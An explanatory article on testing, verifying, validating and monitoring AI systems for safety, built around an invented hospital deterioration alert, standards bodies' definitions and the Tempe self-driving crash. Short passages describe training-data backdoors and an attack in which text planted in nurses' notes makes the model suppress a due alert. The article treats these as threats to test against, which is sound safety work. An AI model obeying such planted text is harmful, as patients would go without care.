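# Testing, verifying, validating and monitoring AI systems for safety

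## Four activities and the safety objectives they serve

People who build, buy or approve an AI system use testing, verification, validation and monitoring to gather evidence that it is safe to use. Testing means running the system, or a part of it, on chosen inputs by a set procedure and measuring what it does. Verification is checking that the system meets its written specification. Validation is checking that it meets the needs of its intended use in its real setting. Monitoring is observing the system and its effects during use, with responses the team has set in advance.

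Medicine, manufacturing and nuclear power relied on such checks long before AI. The checks are harder to apply to AI because most AI systems now contain a model that a computer derived from examples, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. According to *Safety*, a chapter of a Carnegie Mellon textbook on machine learning, learned models have no meaningful functional specification, and for some tasks nobody can say what a correct output would be. The chapter recommends treating the model as an unreliable component and designing the surrounding system to stay safe when the model fails.

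A hypothetical hospital alert system reads patients' vital signs and nurses' notes, and warns staff when a patient may deteriorate. A learned model turns the readings and notes into a risk score. The system also includes the bedside sensors, the records software that supplies the notes, the screen that shows the warning, and the nurse who decides whether to act on it. A failure in any of these can leave a sick patient unattended, however good the model is. Safety depends on the whole system, so a hospital that makes its ordinary rounds whether or not the alert fires can be safe with a fairly mediocre model.

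### The objectives

The textbook defines a safe system as one that prevents accidents, which are unplanned events that cause harm. Teams can't measure this directly before accidents happen, so they look for measurable properties that make accidents less likely. David Leslie named four such properties in his 2019 guide to AI ethics and safety for the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Accuracy, reliability, security and robustness are the safety objectives, the properties a system must have to be safe.

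Accuracy in its plain sense is the proportion of outputs that are correct, but it can be very misleading. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 50 of every 1,000 patients on the hospital's wards deteriorate. A program that never raises an alert is right about the other 950, so it is 95% accurate, but it is useless because it misses every patient who deteriorates. Leslie suggested weighting errors by how serious they are, or measuring how well the system detects the rare event. The broader term "performance" means how often the outputs are right, with more serious errors given more weight. For the hospital, a missed deterioration will count far more than a false alarm, though false alarms also do harm because nurses who hear too many stop paying attention to them.

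Reliability is consistent behaviour, as specified, under normal conditions. It differs from performance because a reliable system can still be wrong. If the specification prescribes a low score for a breathing pattern that is in fact a danger sign, and the alert gives that score every time, then the alert is reliable and the fault is in the specification.

Robustness means that a system keeps behaving acceptably when conditions are unusual, degraded or hostile. On a ward, such conditions might include a sensor that has slipped off, a note full of abbreviations new to the model, or a mass-casualty night when half the readings arrive late. Learned models can fail under such conditions in ways that no human would. In Leslie's example from image recognition, changing a few pixels too slightly for the eye to notice can make a model label a panda as a gibbon with very high confidence.

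Security means protecting the system's integrity, availability and confidential information from attack. Some attacks are specific to machine learning. For example, an attacker who tampers with the training data can plant a "backdoor", so that the finished model works normally until it receives an input the attacker has chosen. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026), a draft taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), covers this kind of data poisoning, along with evasion (manipulating the inputs to a finished model), privacy breaches, and abuse (misusing a working system for one's own purposes).

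Robustness and security overlap, and Leslie lists adversarial attacks as a risk to both. They can be separated by treating robustness as how the alert behaves once a doctored note has reached it, and security as whether anyone can get a doctored note in, alter the model, shut it down or read the patients' records. Security therefore covers much more than the model. NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025), an outline for a future standard, says that if an organisation measures only the security of the model, its findings leave out the infrastructure and do not describe the security of the system at all.

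CDDO's *How do we test and assure AI in government* (2025) introduces the British government's testing framework, which includes robustness among its core quality attributes, alongside fairness, explainability, autonomy and evolution. Leslie's guide also covers fairness and transparency, but outside its safety section. The four objectives are technical conditions for safety, and a system could satisfy all of them and still treat some patients unjustly.

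### The activities

Leslie's guide also pairs the objectives with activities. It calls on teams to consider accuracy, reliability, security and robustness at every stage of a project, through testing, validating, verifying and monitoring. It also calls for self-assessments, in which team members judge their own design choices against the objectives. The team logs these assessments in one running document so that later reviewers can see what the team believed at each point.

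That guide grew into a course. The Alan Turing Institute (2024) traces its workbooks on AI ethics and governance to work its Public Policy Programme did with the government's Office for Artificial Intelligence in 2019. In 2021 the UK's National AI Strategy recommended turning the official guidance into practical workbooks, and eight followed. The sixth, *AI Safety in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2024), lists the core components of AI safety as reliability, performance, robustness and security. "Performance" replaces "accuracy" in that list, although the Institute's course page still uses "accuracy and performance".

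The safety section of the 2019 guide names the activities without defining them. The definitions come from standards bodies, mainly NIST and ISO/IEC, the joint publishing name of two international standards organisations. In its specification 42119-2 on testing AI systems, ISO/IEC (2025) defines verification as confirming, with objective evidence, that a system fulfils its specified requirements. It defines validation in nearly the same words, but the requirements are those of a specific intended use.

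Because of that difference in wording, a supplier can verify the hospital alert in its own offices with only the specification. If the specification says that every alert must name the vital sign that triggered it, an engineer can check that. But validation, as NIST notes, is impossible without knowledge of the user and the context. The nurses on these wards may write up their notes at the end of a shift, so that the model receives them hours late. The alert would then meet its specification but come too late to help, and nobody would discover this without looking at the ward.

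Monitoring is necessary because the results of testing, verification and validation go out of date. Leslie describes how a trained model reflects the world as it was when its data was collected, while the world keeps changing. For example, a new admissions policy may bring a hospital older patients, or a new drug may change which heart rates are dangerous. Such changes are called drift, whether they occur in the inputs or in the relation between inputs and correct outputs.

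The four activities differ in kind, although many project plans show them as parallel lines of work. Testing is a method, while verification and validation are purposes that a team may pursue by testing or by other means. Monitoring differs from the other three in when it happens.

One test can serve several of these activities. The hospital runs the alert on the stored records of 1,000 past patients and counts how many of the 50 deteriorations it catches. If the specification sets a minimum, which the team will have derived from the performance objective, comparing the count with that minimum is verification. The same count can support validation if the hospital also knows that the records come from wards like those where the alert will run, and that the warnings came early enough for a nurse to act. If staff repeat the test every few months on recent patients, it becomes part of monitoring.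 ISO/IEC describes monitoring a model as periodically repeating the tests that the team ran at the start.

Verification and validation can both use methods other than testing. For some properties, an engineer can use formal verification, which is a mathematical proof that a property holds for every input in a defined set. A hospital can learn much of what it needs for validation by interviewing nurses.

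A safety file that reports the same test under verification, validation and monitoring still holds only one kind of evidence. If the hospital's method of deciding which past patients "deteriorated" is faulty, all three entries are wrong, so their agreement doesn't make any of them more reliable.

### Where the official vocabularies disagree

Different standards arrange these terms in incompatible ways. NIST's 2025 outline adds a broader term, evaluation, which covers any determination of how far a system meets a set of criteria, provided the criteria and method are clear and documented. Verification and validation are types of evaluation with particular goals, and testing is one of many methods for carrying it out. Testing is also the most strictly defined, because it requires a measurable characteristic and a procedure that someone else could repeat. Interviews with clinicians, for example,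 would count as evaluation but probably not as testing.

The draft of a companion specification, 42119-3 (ISO/IEC, 2025), starts instead from verification and validation. One category within these is "analysis", which consists of formal methods, simulation and evaluation and "complements but does not involve testing". Evaluation thus moves from the top category to a subcategory of analysis, and testing moves from a subcategory of evaluation to a category alongside analysis.

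The ISO/IEC scheme is hard to apply consistently. The draft lists user acceptance testing and performance benchmarking as examples of evaluation, but NIST gives scoring a system on a specified dataset as an example of a test. Static analysis, which means examining code without running it, counts as a formal method in the 42119-3 draft and so falls outside testing, but the published 42119-2 gives it as an example of "static testing". It is simpler to use "testing" only when someone runs something, and to treat reviews of code or documents as a way of verifying.

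Monitoring is not a separate category in either scheme. NIST's usual abbreviation, TEVV, stands for testing, evaluation, verification and validation, and the NIST outline includes monitoring only as continuous or repeated evaluation. The 42119-3 draft puts drift detection and ongoing monitoring under evaluation, but alerts that depend on predetermined formal constraints under formal methods.

None of this looks close to resolution. The 42119-3 draft went back to its committee in October 2025. ISO/IEC (2026) registered a second version in February 2026, and that version was still on sale as a final draft in August. NIST was still listing its own proposal as an outline that month. On 7 August it also opened a new draft, AI 200-2, for public comment. NIST's announcement, *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (2026), lists the definition and use of the four TEVV terms as the first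 topic for comment. The draft mainly offers a method for designing an evaluation around an organisation's own aims. Marks (2026), in *NIST Is Offering a New AI Evaluation Framework, Not Another Compliance Checklist*, gives the method's stages as articulate and organise, define and construct, apply and measure, and synthesise and interrogate.

For now, three facts about a piece of evidence matter more to readers of a safety report than its label: whether anyone ran the system, what they compared the results with, and when they did so. Under NIST's definition, a supplier who sells the alert as "validated" before knowing which hospital will use it has not validated it for that hospital, even if its benchmark results are excellent. Marks, who advises companies on risk, wants buyers to find out whether such results are evidence about their own intended use.

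### The "validation set" is something else

Machine-learning engineers use the word "validation" in a largely unrelated sense. They usually divide their data into three parts. They use training data to fit the model, validation data to compare candidate models and tune hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the number of layers in a network), and test data to assess the final model. ISO/IEC requires the test data to be separate from the other two parts. It also gives "development data" as another name for validation data, and wider use of that name would reduce the confusion.

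A good score on a validation set does not show that a system suits its intended use. It also tends to overstate the model's performance, because the team picked the model for having that score. Suppose a team trains twenty candidates, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and scores them on 200 validation cases. The scores will vary by chance, with a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2 / 200}$, or about 2.8 percentage points. The highest of twenty independent scores lies on average about 1.9 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner will score around 85% even though it is no better than the rest. Real candidates tend to make the same mistakes, which reduces this gap but does not eliminate it. Testing the winner on fresh data would give an estimate of about 80%.

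"Reliability" also has two meanings. In NIST's outline, it can refer to the consistency of an evaluation method's measurements rather than the consistency of the system.

### Which activity serves which objective

The activities do not contribute equally to every objective. In the table, a circle (○) marks a cell where the activity adds little.

| | Performance | Reliability | Robustness | Security |
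|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing | Measures how often outputs are right on sampled cases | Shows whether repeated runs under normal load agree | Measures how far results fall with noisy, missing or extreme inputs | Finds weaknesses through simulated attacks |
| Verification | ○ Compares measured error rates with the specified limit | Checks behaviour against the specification, point by point | Can prove that small changes in input leave the output within bounds | Checks that access controls and data handling match the design |
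| Validation | Shows whether correct outputs lead to better decisions in real use | ○ Checks that the "normal conditions" in the specification are the actual ones | Checks that the disruptions in the tests are ones the setting produces | ○ Shows whether staff can work within the controls |
| Monitoring | Tracks error rates as outcomes become known, and detects drift | Records outages, delays and inconsistent outputs | Catches unusual conditions that nobody thought to test | Detects attacks under way and weaknesses that come to light later |

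Verification adds little on performance because of the gap that the Carnegie Mellon chapter describes. A specification can state how often the alert must be right, but not what the right answer is for each patient. Testing measures how often the alert is right, and verification only compares that figure with the specification. Verification matters more for reliability, because reliability is conformity to a specification. Validation may well reveal that the specification is a bad one, but that doesn't make the system unreliable. A trial on a ward full of cooperative staff reveals little about security because it includes no determined attacker.

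Engineers can prove robustness properties for small networks, but formal verification of large models is, in NIST's words, "not generally achievable". A hospital whose alert uses a large language model to read the notes should expect to rely on testing to assess robustness.

Monitoring is important for security because attackers adapt to whatever defences they find. A clean result from last year's simulated attacks is therefore weak evidence that a system is secure this year. In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof in support of a security model in which operators continuously monitor and update their AI systems. The proof extends the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems to AI.

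## Turning a safety objective into requirements that can be checked

To test the hospital alert for robustness, a tester needs a requirement derived from a safety objective. A requirement is a checkable statement with a measure, a threshold and the conditions in which it holds. "The alert shall cope with poor readings" is not a requirement, because two honest testers could run the same trial and disagree about whether the alert passed.

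The University of York has published AMLAS (Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems), a procedure for turning objectives into requirements. *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) divides the work into six stages. The first two produce the requirements, and the rest cover data, training, verification and deployment. The method is mainly for models that learn from labelled examples before release, though *Assuring the Safety of Reinforcement Learning Components* (2025) adapts it to systems that learn by trial and error.

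### From harms to requirements

The first step is to identify the possible harms. Safety engineers call a condition that could lead to harm a hazard. *Understanding AI Risks in Transportation* (Yu, Hulse and Irshad, 2024) defines risk as a combination of the harm's probability and its severity. On the hospital's wards, the worst harm is that a patient deteriorates and nobody comes to help.

The team then traces how the system could contribute to the harm. The model might score a sick patient too low (a performance failure). It might score the patient correctly, but the result gets lost or lands on someone else's chart (a reliability failure). A small error in a reading might push the score below the alert threshold (a robustness failure). Or someone might have planted a sentence in the notes that leads the model to treat the patient as stable (a security failure). Each failure needs its own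 requirement, even though the harm is the same.

Severity alone is a poor guide to which hazards matter. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS in full to a pedestrian emergency braking system in a simulated car. In a hazard workshop, the team identified two hazards, missing a pedestrian and braking needlessly. Needless braking is somewhat less severe, but the driver has almost no chance to counteract it, whereas the driver can still brake if the system misses a pedestrian. The team wrote a requirement for each hazard.

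Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, warn that teams often overlook hazards because they draw the system boundary too narrowly. For the alert, the boundary should include changes in how nurses work once they have it. If they check on quiet patients less often, a deterioration that the alert misses is more dangerous than it would have been without the alert.

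Next the team decides how much of the task the learned component must do. In the York pedestrian example, the component must identify people on or near a crossing and locate them correctly when the car is 50 metres away. At this stage the requirement includes no machine-learning measure. It can be less strict if another component or a person provides a working backup.

In the second stage, the team translates this into requirements that a model can pass or fail. One requirement sets a minimum accuracy of 0.93 for detecting people in a given area. This could mean detecting 93% of the people present, which would be a meaningful test. But it could also mean classifying 93% of all camera frames correctly. If people appear in only 5% of frames, a detector that never detects anyone would then be 95% accurate and pass.

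The team should therefore validate the requirements before building to them. Hawkins and colleagues describe two common ways to do this. Experts can review the documents, or engineers can simulate a system that meets the requirements and see what happens. The hospital could run such a simulation with little effort by working through a month of ward records with an imaginary alert that only just meets every threshold.

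### Operating conditions

A threshold means little unless the team states the operating conditions in which it applies. These are the range of settings, inputs and users that the system is for. In driving, engineers call them the operational design domain. The invented hospital limits its alert to adults on general wards, with notes typed in English and readings from its own monitors, so its requirements don't cover children or patients in intensive care.

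*Safety Assurance of Machine Learning for Autonomous Systems* (Paterson, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) uses a stop-sign detector as an example. The conditions include four levels of rain, several angles of glare, and signs with up to half their area hidden. The detector must meet its threshold across all of these ranges, because a detector that performs well on average could still fail in fog.

The team also needs to say how common each condition is. Wiesbrock (2026), in *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains*, imagines a classifier that recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs. A tester who uses 900 cats and 100 dogs will measure 94% accuracy, and one who uses 100 cats and 900 dogs will measure 86%. With cats and dogs in the proportions found in Germany, the accuracy is 90.7%. A supplier of ward alerts could shift its results in the same way, without dishonesty, by testing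 on wards where deterioration is easy to spot.

### Choosing the thresholds

Thresholds can be based on how well people already do the job. Paterson and colleagues take the number of stop signs that a careful, competent driver would miss in 1,000 miles and divide it by the number of signs on such a journey. This gives a tolerable chance of missing any one sign. The camera films each sign in many frames, so the detector can safely miss it in some of them. Paterson and colleagues require detection in 95% of frames within 80 metres and false detections in fewer than 1% of frames. At 30 frames a second, a 1% rate would still mean a false detection about every three seconds, so the limit makes sense only if later software waits until a sign is detected in several frames.

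A baseline set by human performance or an existing tool can also be too low. Hospitals across NHS England use NEWS2, a score that staff calculate from vital signs. *A High-Precision Time-Varying Survival Model for Early Prediction of Patient Deterioration* reports that NEWS2 produces many false positives, so an alert that only matched its performance would too.

Aviation engineers more often start from a tolerable risk. Pai (2025), in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, does this for a system that warns pilots who are taxiing towards a "no entry" sign. Regulators tolerate a minor failure of this kind about once in 1,000 flight hours. An analysis of how the parts can fail allots 4 in 10,000 flights to missed signs, and Pai uses half of that, 2 in 10,000, because a flight meets two signs on average. The system takes 12 images of each sign and needs to detect it in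 at least 6, so it fails if it misses 7 or more. If $p$ is the chance of missing the sign in one image, the chance of failure is

$$\sum_{i=7}^{12}\binom{12}{i}p^i(1-p)^{12-i}.$$

The chance of failure reaches 2 in 10,000 when $p$ is about 0.124. Pai leaves some margin by setting the requirement at 0.1. The model can then miss one image in ten while the system misses only about 1 sign in 20,000.

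The formula treats the 12 images as independent. If glare instead hid the sign in either all of them or none, the system would fail one time in ten, which is 500 times the target.

The third consideration is how much harm each kind of error does. Suppose that checking a patient who is deteriorating brings a benefit $b$, and a needless check does harm $c$. Alerting is worthwhile for a patient whose risk is $p$ if $pb > (1-p)c$, which means $p > c/(b+c)$. If finding one deteriorating patient is worth nine needless checks, the system should alert nurses to any patient whose risk is above 10%. Few hospitals could defend a specific value for $b$, but any alert threshold implies a value relative to $c$, and it is better for clinicians to debate that value openly than for an engineer to set it by default.

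Overall accuracy ignores these consequences, and for rare events it can rank systems in the wrong order. On the invented wards, 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate. *Prediction of Clinical Deterioration in Hospitalized Adult Patients with Hematologic Malignancies* gives a rate of 5–10% for serious adverse events in hospital, so this is at the low end. An alert that finds 40 of the 50 but also raises 160 false alarms is wrong about 170 patients, so its accuracy is 83%. It would rank below the program that never raises an alert, which scores 95%.

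The College of Policing's *Validation and verification* gives British police forces similar advice. It rules out accuracy for rare events and recommends recall and precision instead. Recall, which doctors call sensitivity, is the share of real events that the system finds. Precision is the share of its alerts that are correct. *Why the C-statistic is not informative to evaluate early warning scores* makes much the same case for hospitals, where recall reflects the benefit of an alert and precision reflects the burden on staff. Neither measure is enough alone, since a system that raises an alert for every patient has perfect recall.

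### The hospital's four requirements

The hospital writes one requirement for each objective. The figures are invented, and a real hospital would need many more requirements, including some to protect patients' records.

| | Measure and threshold | Conditions | Confidence level | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1, performance | The alert finds at least 80% of patients who deteriorate, and at least 20% of its alerts are correct | Adults on general wards, in their usual mix | 95% for each part | Chief nurse |
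| R2, reliability | Fewer than 1 in 1,000 records lead to a lost or misdirected result | Normal load | 95% | Head of clinical records |
| R3, robustness | The risk score moves by at most 0.08 | Readings shift within measurement error | None: the limit applies to every case | Supplier's chief engineer |
| R4, security | Planted text suppresses a due alert in fewer than 1% of attempts | Attackers can write in the notes but cannot alter the software | 95% | Head of information security |

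The confidence level reduces the risk that an alert passes by luck. An alert that scores just over 80% on a small sample may have a true rate well below that. The hospital therefore compares the threshold with a confidence bound, a limit calculated from the results so that the true rate would fall within it in 95% of repeated tests. Stricter thresholds need larger samples. R3 has no confidence level because it is not a rate, and a single counterexample violates it.

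R1 allows four false alarms for every correct alert. With 50 deteriorations per 1,000 patients and one alert per patient, that means up to 160 needless checks for 40 patients found. At ten minutes each, the needless checks would take about 27 hours of nursing time. The chief nurse has to decide whether the wards can spare that time, which is one reason to make a named person responsible for each requirement.

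R1 is also ambitious. *Development and Validation of a Machine Learning Algorithm Using Clinical Pages* reports that a model, at its lowest alert threshold, found 74% of deteriorations within six hours, with 13% of its alerts correct. A stricter threshold raised precision to 41% but cut recall to 29%. The Epic Deterioration Index, a commercial score, found 51% of deteriorations, with 14% of its alerts correct. None of these results would satisfy R1, though studies count patients and alerts in different ways. Recall also depends on the time window. At one fixed threshold, the same model found 61.9% of events within three hours but 46.9% within twelve. The full text of R1 must therefore list the events that count as deterioration and specify how far ahead an alert must come.

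R3 limits the effect of measurement error but does not eliminate it. If the score runs from 0 to 1, measurement error can still put a patient on the wrong side of the alert line, but only if their score is within 0.08 of it.

### The Tempe crash

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car run by Uber's Advanced Technologies Group killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report, reconstructs the last seconds before the crash from the car's data.

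The car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was doing 44 mph. The software never classified her as a pedestrian. It switched between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and at each switch it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not work out that she was crossing. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical file from the investigation, the design "did not include a consideration for jaywalking pedestrians". Away from a crosswalk, the software could predict a crossing only if it kept classifying the person as a pedestrian and observed their movement.

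Uber's driving system recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, then delayed braking for one second. Uber had designed this delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. By the end of the delay, the permitted braking could no longer prevent a collision, so the design called for a warning sound and a gradual slowdown.

The system reported no faults, and in these respects it behaved as Uber had designed it to. The road, the speed and the darkness were all within Uber's limits for testing. A check against the specification would not have caught the problem, because the design itself lacked the necessary provision. The hazard was already known. Uber's fleet had driven the route about 50,000 times, its operators had occasionally met people crossing mid-block, and their training covered it.

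NTSB found that the probable cause was the human operator's failure to watch the road while streaming a video on a phone. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react. This does not excuse the design, which relied on the operator in this kind of emergency. Uber filmed its operators, but supervisors rarely reviewed the recordings, and five months before the crash the company had cut operators from two per car to one. NTSB listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor oversight of operators among the contributing factors. A hospital leaves a similar gap if it counts on nurses to catch what the alert misses but sets no requirement for their rounds.

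Uber later changed the software to account for people crossing the road anywhere and to keep an object's history when its classification changed. When the company replayed the crash data through the new version, the simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact. The new version also had other changes, so the simulation does not show how much the missing provision alone mattered.

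### Objectives that resist measurement

Hawkins and colleagues describe a "semantic gap" between what people want from a system and what they manage to write down. This gap widens when software takes over perception and judgement. An experienced nurse told to "keep an eye on bed 12" knows roughly what to look for, but nobody has had to write a list of those signs. Machine-learning teams often leave this kind of knowledge implicit in the training data, which works badly for safety because dangerous events are rare in that data.

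Teams often measure a proxy for their requirements. Paterson and colleagues combine three requirements for the stop-sign detector (finding signs, avoiding false ones and placing them correctly) into a single score, mean average precision, which must be at least 0.90. They accept that someone must then show that a detector with this score meets all three. This is hard to show because strength on one requirement can offset weakness on another, and the 2021 guidance itself warns against relying on one measure.

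Expert judgement can measure qualities such as clear writing. For tools that draft witness statements, the College of Policing suggests giving the same interview transcript to the tool and to an officer who routinely writes them, then showing an expert both statements in random order. The hospital could compare the wording of its alerts with a nurse's handover in the same way, and require that experts prefer the alert at least half the time.

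R4 has a different weakness because attacks, unlike patients arriving on a ward, have no natural mix. The "1% of attempts" therefore refers only to the attempts that the testers made, and a cleverer attacker could raise the rate with no change to the alert. The percentage means very little unless the hospital states who made the attempts, what they knew and how long they had.

When no measure of the objective is good enough, the hospital can set a requirement on something related that it can check. For example, it is hard to measure whether nurses trust the alert to the right degree, so the hospital can require them to check every patient at fixed intervals, whether or not the alert has fired, and audit the charts to see that they do.

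## Testing performance and reliability

The hospital can check R1 and R2 by running the alert on a set of cases and counting how often it fails. In ordinary software, a failed test usually leads a programmer to a fault in the code, which the programmer can then fix. A learned model has no such line of code to repair, as Wiesbrock explains, and it will always get some cases wrong. One missed patient is therefore weak evidence against the alert, and the hospital needs to estimate the failure rate from a sample.

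To test performance and reliability, the team chooses which part of the system to test, draws test cases from the system's operating conditions, sets the pass rule, runs the test and reports the result with its uncertainty. The team has to set the pass rule before running the test, because someone who has already seen the results can nearly always find a rule that those results satisfy.

### Which part to test

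*Artificial intelligence — Testing of AI — Part 2* (ISO/IEC 42119-2, 2025) sets out a sequence of test levels. Testers of ordinary software check single units of code, then whether the units work together (integration), then the complete system, and finally whether its users accept it. For AI systems, the specification adds two levels between units and integration, one for the data and one for the model.

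The hospital's data tests would look for patients entered twice, readings with the wrong time, and deteriorations that nobody recorded. Testers score a model against answers they call "ground truth", but ISO/IEC notes that these need not match the real world. If a patient collapsed after a transfer but the records list them as stable, the test will count a correct alert as a false alarm.

Model tests are quick to run, since a computer can score thousands of stored records overnight. But they can't check R2, because results get lost or misdirected after they leave the model, on the way to the chart. They can also overstate the alert's performance on R1, because stored records include notes that nurses wrote hours after the event, some of which may describe the deterioration itself. The hospital should therefore replay each record as it stood at the time and pass it through the complete system.

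### Drawing the cases

The simplest method is random sampling. The hospital lists every adult who deteriorated on its general wards last year and picks 200 by lottery. The sample will have roughly the same mix of cases as the wards, and the usual formulas for uncertainty apply. However, random sampling may include too few rare cases, or none. If 1% of deteriorations involve an old type of monitor, a sample of 200 will include two of them on average, and about 13% of such samples will include none.

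With stratified sampling, the team divides the cases into groups, such as day and night, and decides how many to draw from each. This guarantees enough cases in the small groups, but the team must then weight each group's result by its share of real use.

Scenario-based sampling starts from situations that engineers write out in advance, such as a patient changing wards while a reading is in transit. Scenarios are good at exposing faults, but the share that the system passes depends on how many of each kind the engineers wrote, so it is not a success rate. Wiesbrock has the same objection to combinatorial testing, a standard software method that covers many combinations of conditions in few tests and so tests rare combinations about as often as common ones. The hospital would do best to estimate its rates from a random or stratified sample and use scenarios to find faults.

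When the test mix differs from real use, as it did with Wiesbrock's cats and dogs, the team can correct the result if it knows the real mix. Let group $h$ make up a share $W_h$ of real use, and let the system succeed on a share $\hat p_h$ of the $n_h$ test cases from that group. The reweighted rate and its standard error are

$$\hat p=\sum_h W_h\,\hat p_h,\qquad \text{SE}=\sqrt{\sum_h W_h^2\,\frac{\hat p_h(1-\hat p_h)}{n_h}}.$$

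Suppose a rival product finds 162 of 180 patients who deteriorated during the day and 14 of 20 who deteriorated at night. The raw rate is 88%. If 40% of deteriorations on the hospital's wards happen at night, the reweighted rate is $0.6\times 90\%+0.4\times 70\%$, or 82%. The standard error rises from 2.3 to 4.3 percentage points, because the 20 night cases now carry 40% of the weight. Teams often forget this increase and report the reweighted rate with the old standard error.

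Reweighting matters even more for precision. Suppose the rival's supplier had instead tested the product on 200 patients who deteriorated and 200 who did not, and it had raised alerts for 160 of the first group and 40 of the second. In that test, 80% of its alerts would be correct. On wards where 50 of every 1,000 patients deteriorate, the same product would find 40 of them and raise 190 false alarms, so only 17% of its alerts would be correct.

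Weighting cannot help if a group is missing from the test or if the groups are too coarse. Wiesbrock's rule is to keep dividing the groups until the failure rate is about the same throughout each one. He says nobody can fully achieve this in practice, but reports that even a rough model of the real mix gave much better results than combinatorial testing.

An average can also hide a group that the system serves badly. Wiesbrock imagines a railway system that may miss at most 1 in 100 million people on the track. It misses 1 in 10 billion people with light skin and 2 in 100 million people with dark skin. If the two groups are equally large, the average is almost exactly at the limit, although the system misses people with dark skin twice as often as the limit allows. Applying the pass rule to each group separately solves this, but each group then needs its own full sample. If the hospital wanted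 R1 to hold separately on four kinds of ward, it would need about four times as many patients.

### R1 and the size of the sample

A pass rule consists of a threshold, a sample size and a way to allow for chance. Levy and Perl (2026), in *Bounding the Black Box*, want public authorities to fix the acceptable failure probability and the range of inputs before anyone tests a high-risk system. They find no such number in the EU's AI Act, in NIST's risk framework or in the Council of Europe's AI convention. A hospital that buys an alert has to choose its own number, as this one did when it wrote R1.

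In the invented test, the alert finds 172 of 200 patients who deteriorated, or 86%. R1 requires at least 80%, with 95% confidence. The hospital uses the Wilson method, which finds the lowest true rate that is still reasonably compatible with the result. More precisely, it finds the rate $p$ at which the observed rate $\hat p$ would lie exactly $z=1.96$ standard deviations too high:

$$\hat p-p=z\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

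Solving for $p$ gives the lower bound

$$p_L=\frac{\hat p+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}-z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

With 172 of 200, the bound is 80.5%, so the alert passes this part of R1. If the hospital had tested only 100 patients and found 86, the rate would have been the same, but the alert would have failed because the bound would have been 77.9%.

The value 1.96 is for a two-sided 95% interval, which has both a lower and an upper bound. A hospital that cares only about the lower bound could use 1.645 instead, and should say so before the test. The smaller test would still have failed, with a lower bound of 79.3%.

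R1 also requires that at least 20% of alerts be correct. To find 200 deteriorations at a rate of 5%, the hospital needs the records of about 4,000 patients. With 172 correct alerts, the same method allows at most 580 false alarms among the other 3,800 patients. That makes 752 alerts in all, of which 22.9% are correct.

The alert had very little to spare, since 172 is the lowest count out of 200 that passes. An alert whose true rate is 86% would fail such a test nearly half the time. To avoid rejecting good systems, the hospital can choose its sample size with a power calculation, of which Wiesbrock gives a version for failure rates. If $p_0$ is the threshold and $p_1$ is the true rate that the team hopes for, a 90% chance of passing requires about

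$$n=\left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)}+1.28\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1-p_0}\right)^2$$

cases. For 80% and 86%, that is about 420 deteriorations, and so the records of 8,400 patients.

A supplier whose product fails may want to repeat the test. An alert with a true rate of exactly 80% has about a 2% chance of passing the 200-patient test. If it is tested ten times, each time on new patients, it has roughly a one in six chance of passing at least once. A test report should therefore list every attempt, including failures.

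### R2 and the value of a clean run

R2 allows fewer than 1 in 1,000 records to lead to a lost or misdirected result. Such failures are rare enough that the hospital may see none at all during the test, but a clean run does not show that the rate is zero. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of $n$ clean trials in a row is $(1-p)^n$. The highest rate that would still produce a clean run 5% of the time satisfies $(1-p)^n=0.05$, so the 95% upper bound is

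$$p_U=1-(0.05)^{1/n}.$$

With 299 clean trials, the bound is just below 1%. R2 requires a bound below 0.1%, so the hospital needs 2,995 clean trials. For large samples, the bound is close to $3/n$. Unlike the Wilson bound for R1, this bound is one-sided.

Good systems often fail under the zero-failure rule. If the alert's true rate were 1 in 2,000, half the limit, only 22% of such tests would finish without a failure. The hospital could decide in advance to tolerate one failure, but it would then need about 4,740 records. It can't dismiss one failure in 2,995 records as a fluke and keep the original bound.

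The formula assumes that the trials are independent. Suppose the hospital's 2,995 records reach the charts in 30 batches, and a transfer fault misdirects a whole batch. The test then amounts to 30 trials, and the bound is 9.5%, almost a hundred times the limit. Records from the same patient or the same night can also be dependent, though less strongly.

The bound also holds only if the cases are representative. R2 applies under normal load, which includes shift changes and Monday mornings. If the hospital runs the whole test on a quiet Sunday, the bound applies only to quiet Sundays. It also applies only to the version that the hospital tested. When the supplier retrains the model or alters the software, the count of clean trials restarts from zero, unless someone can show that the change could not have affected the result.

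### Failure rates too low to test

The same formula shows how quickly testing becomes impractical. American drivers in 2013 had 1.09 fatalities per 100 million miles. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that self-driving cars would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

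That is the best case, since it assumes no deaths. To estimate a fatality rate of this size to within 20%, the fleet would need to drive 8.8 billion miles, which would take about 400 years. Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot show that their cars' fatality rate is low enough through test driving before release alone. Crashes and injuries are far more common than deaths, so a few million miles without any could support a useful upper bound on their rates. Cars also accumulate miles much faster after release, but the public then shares the risk.

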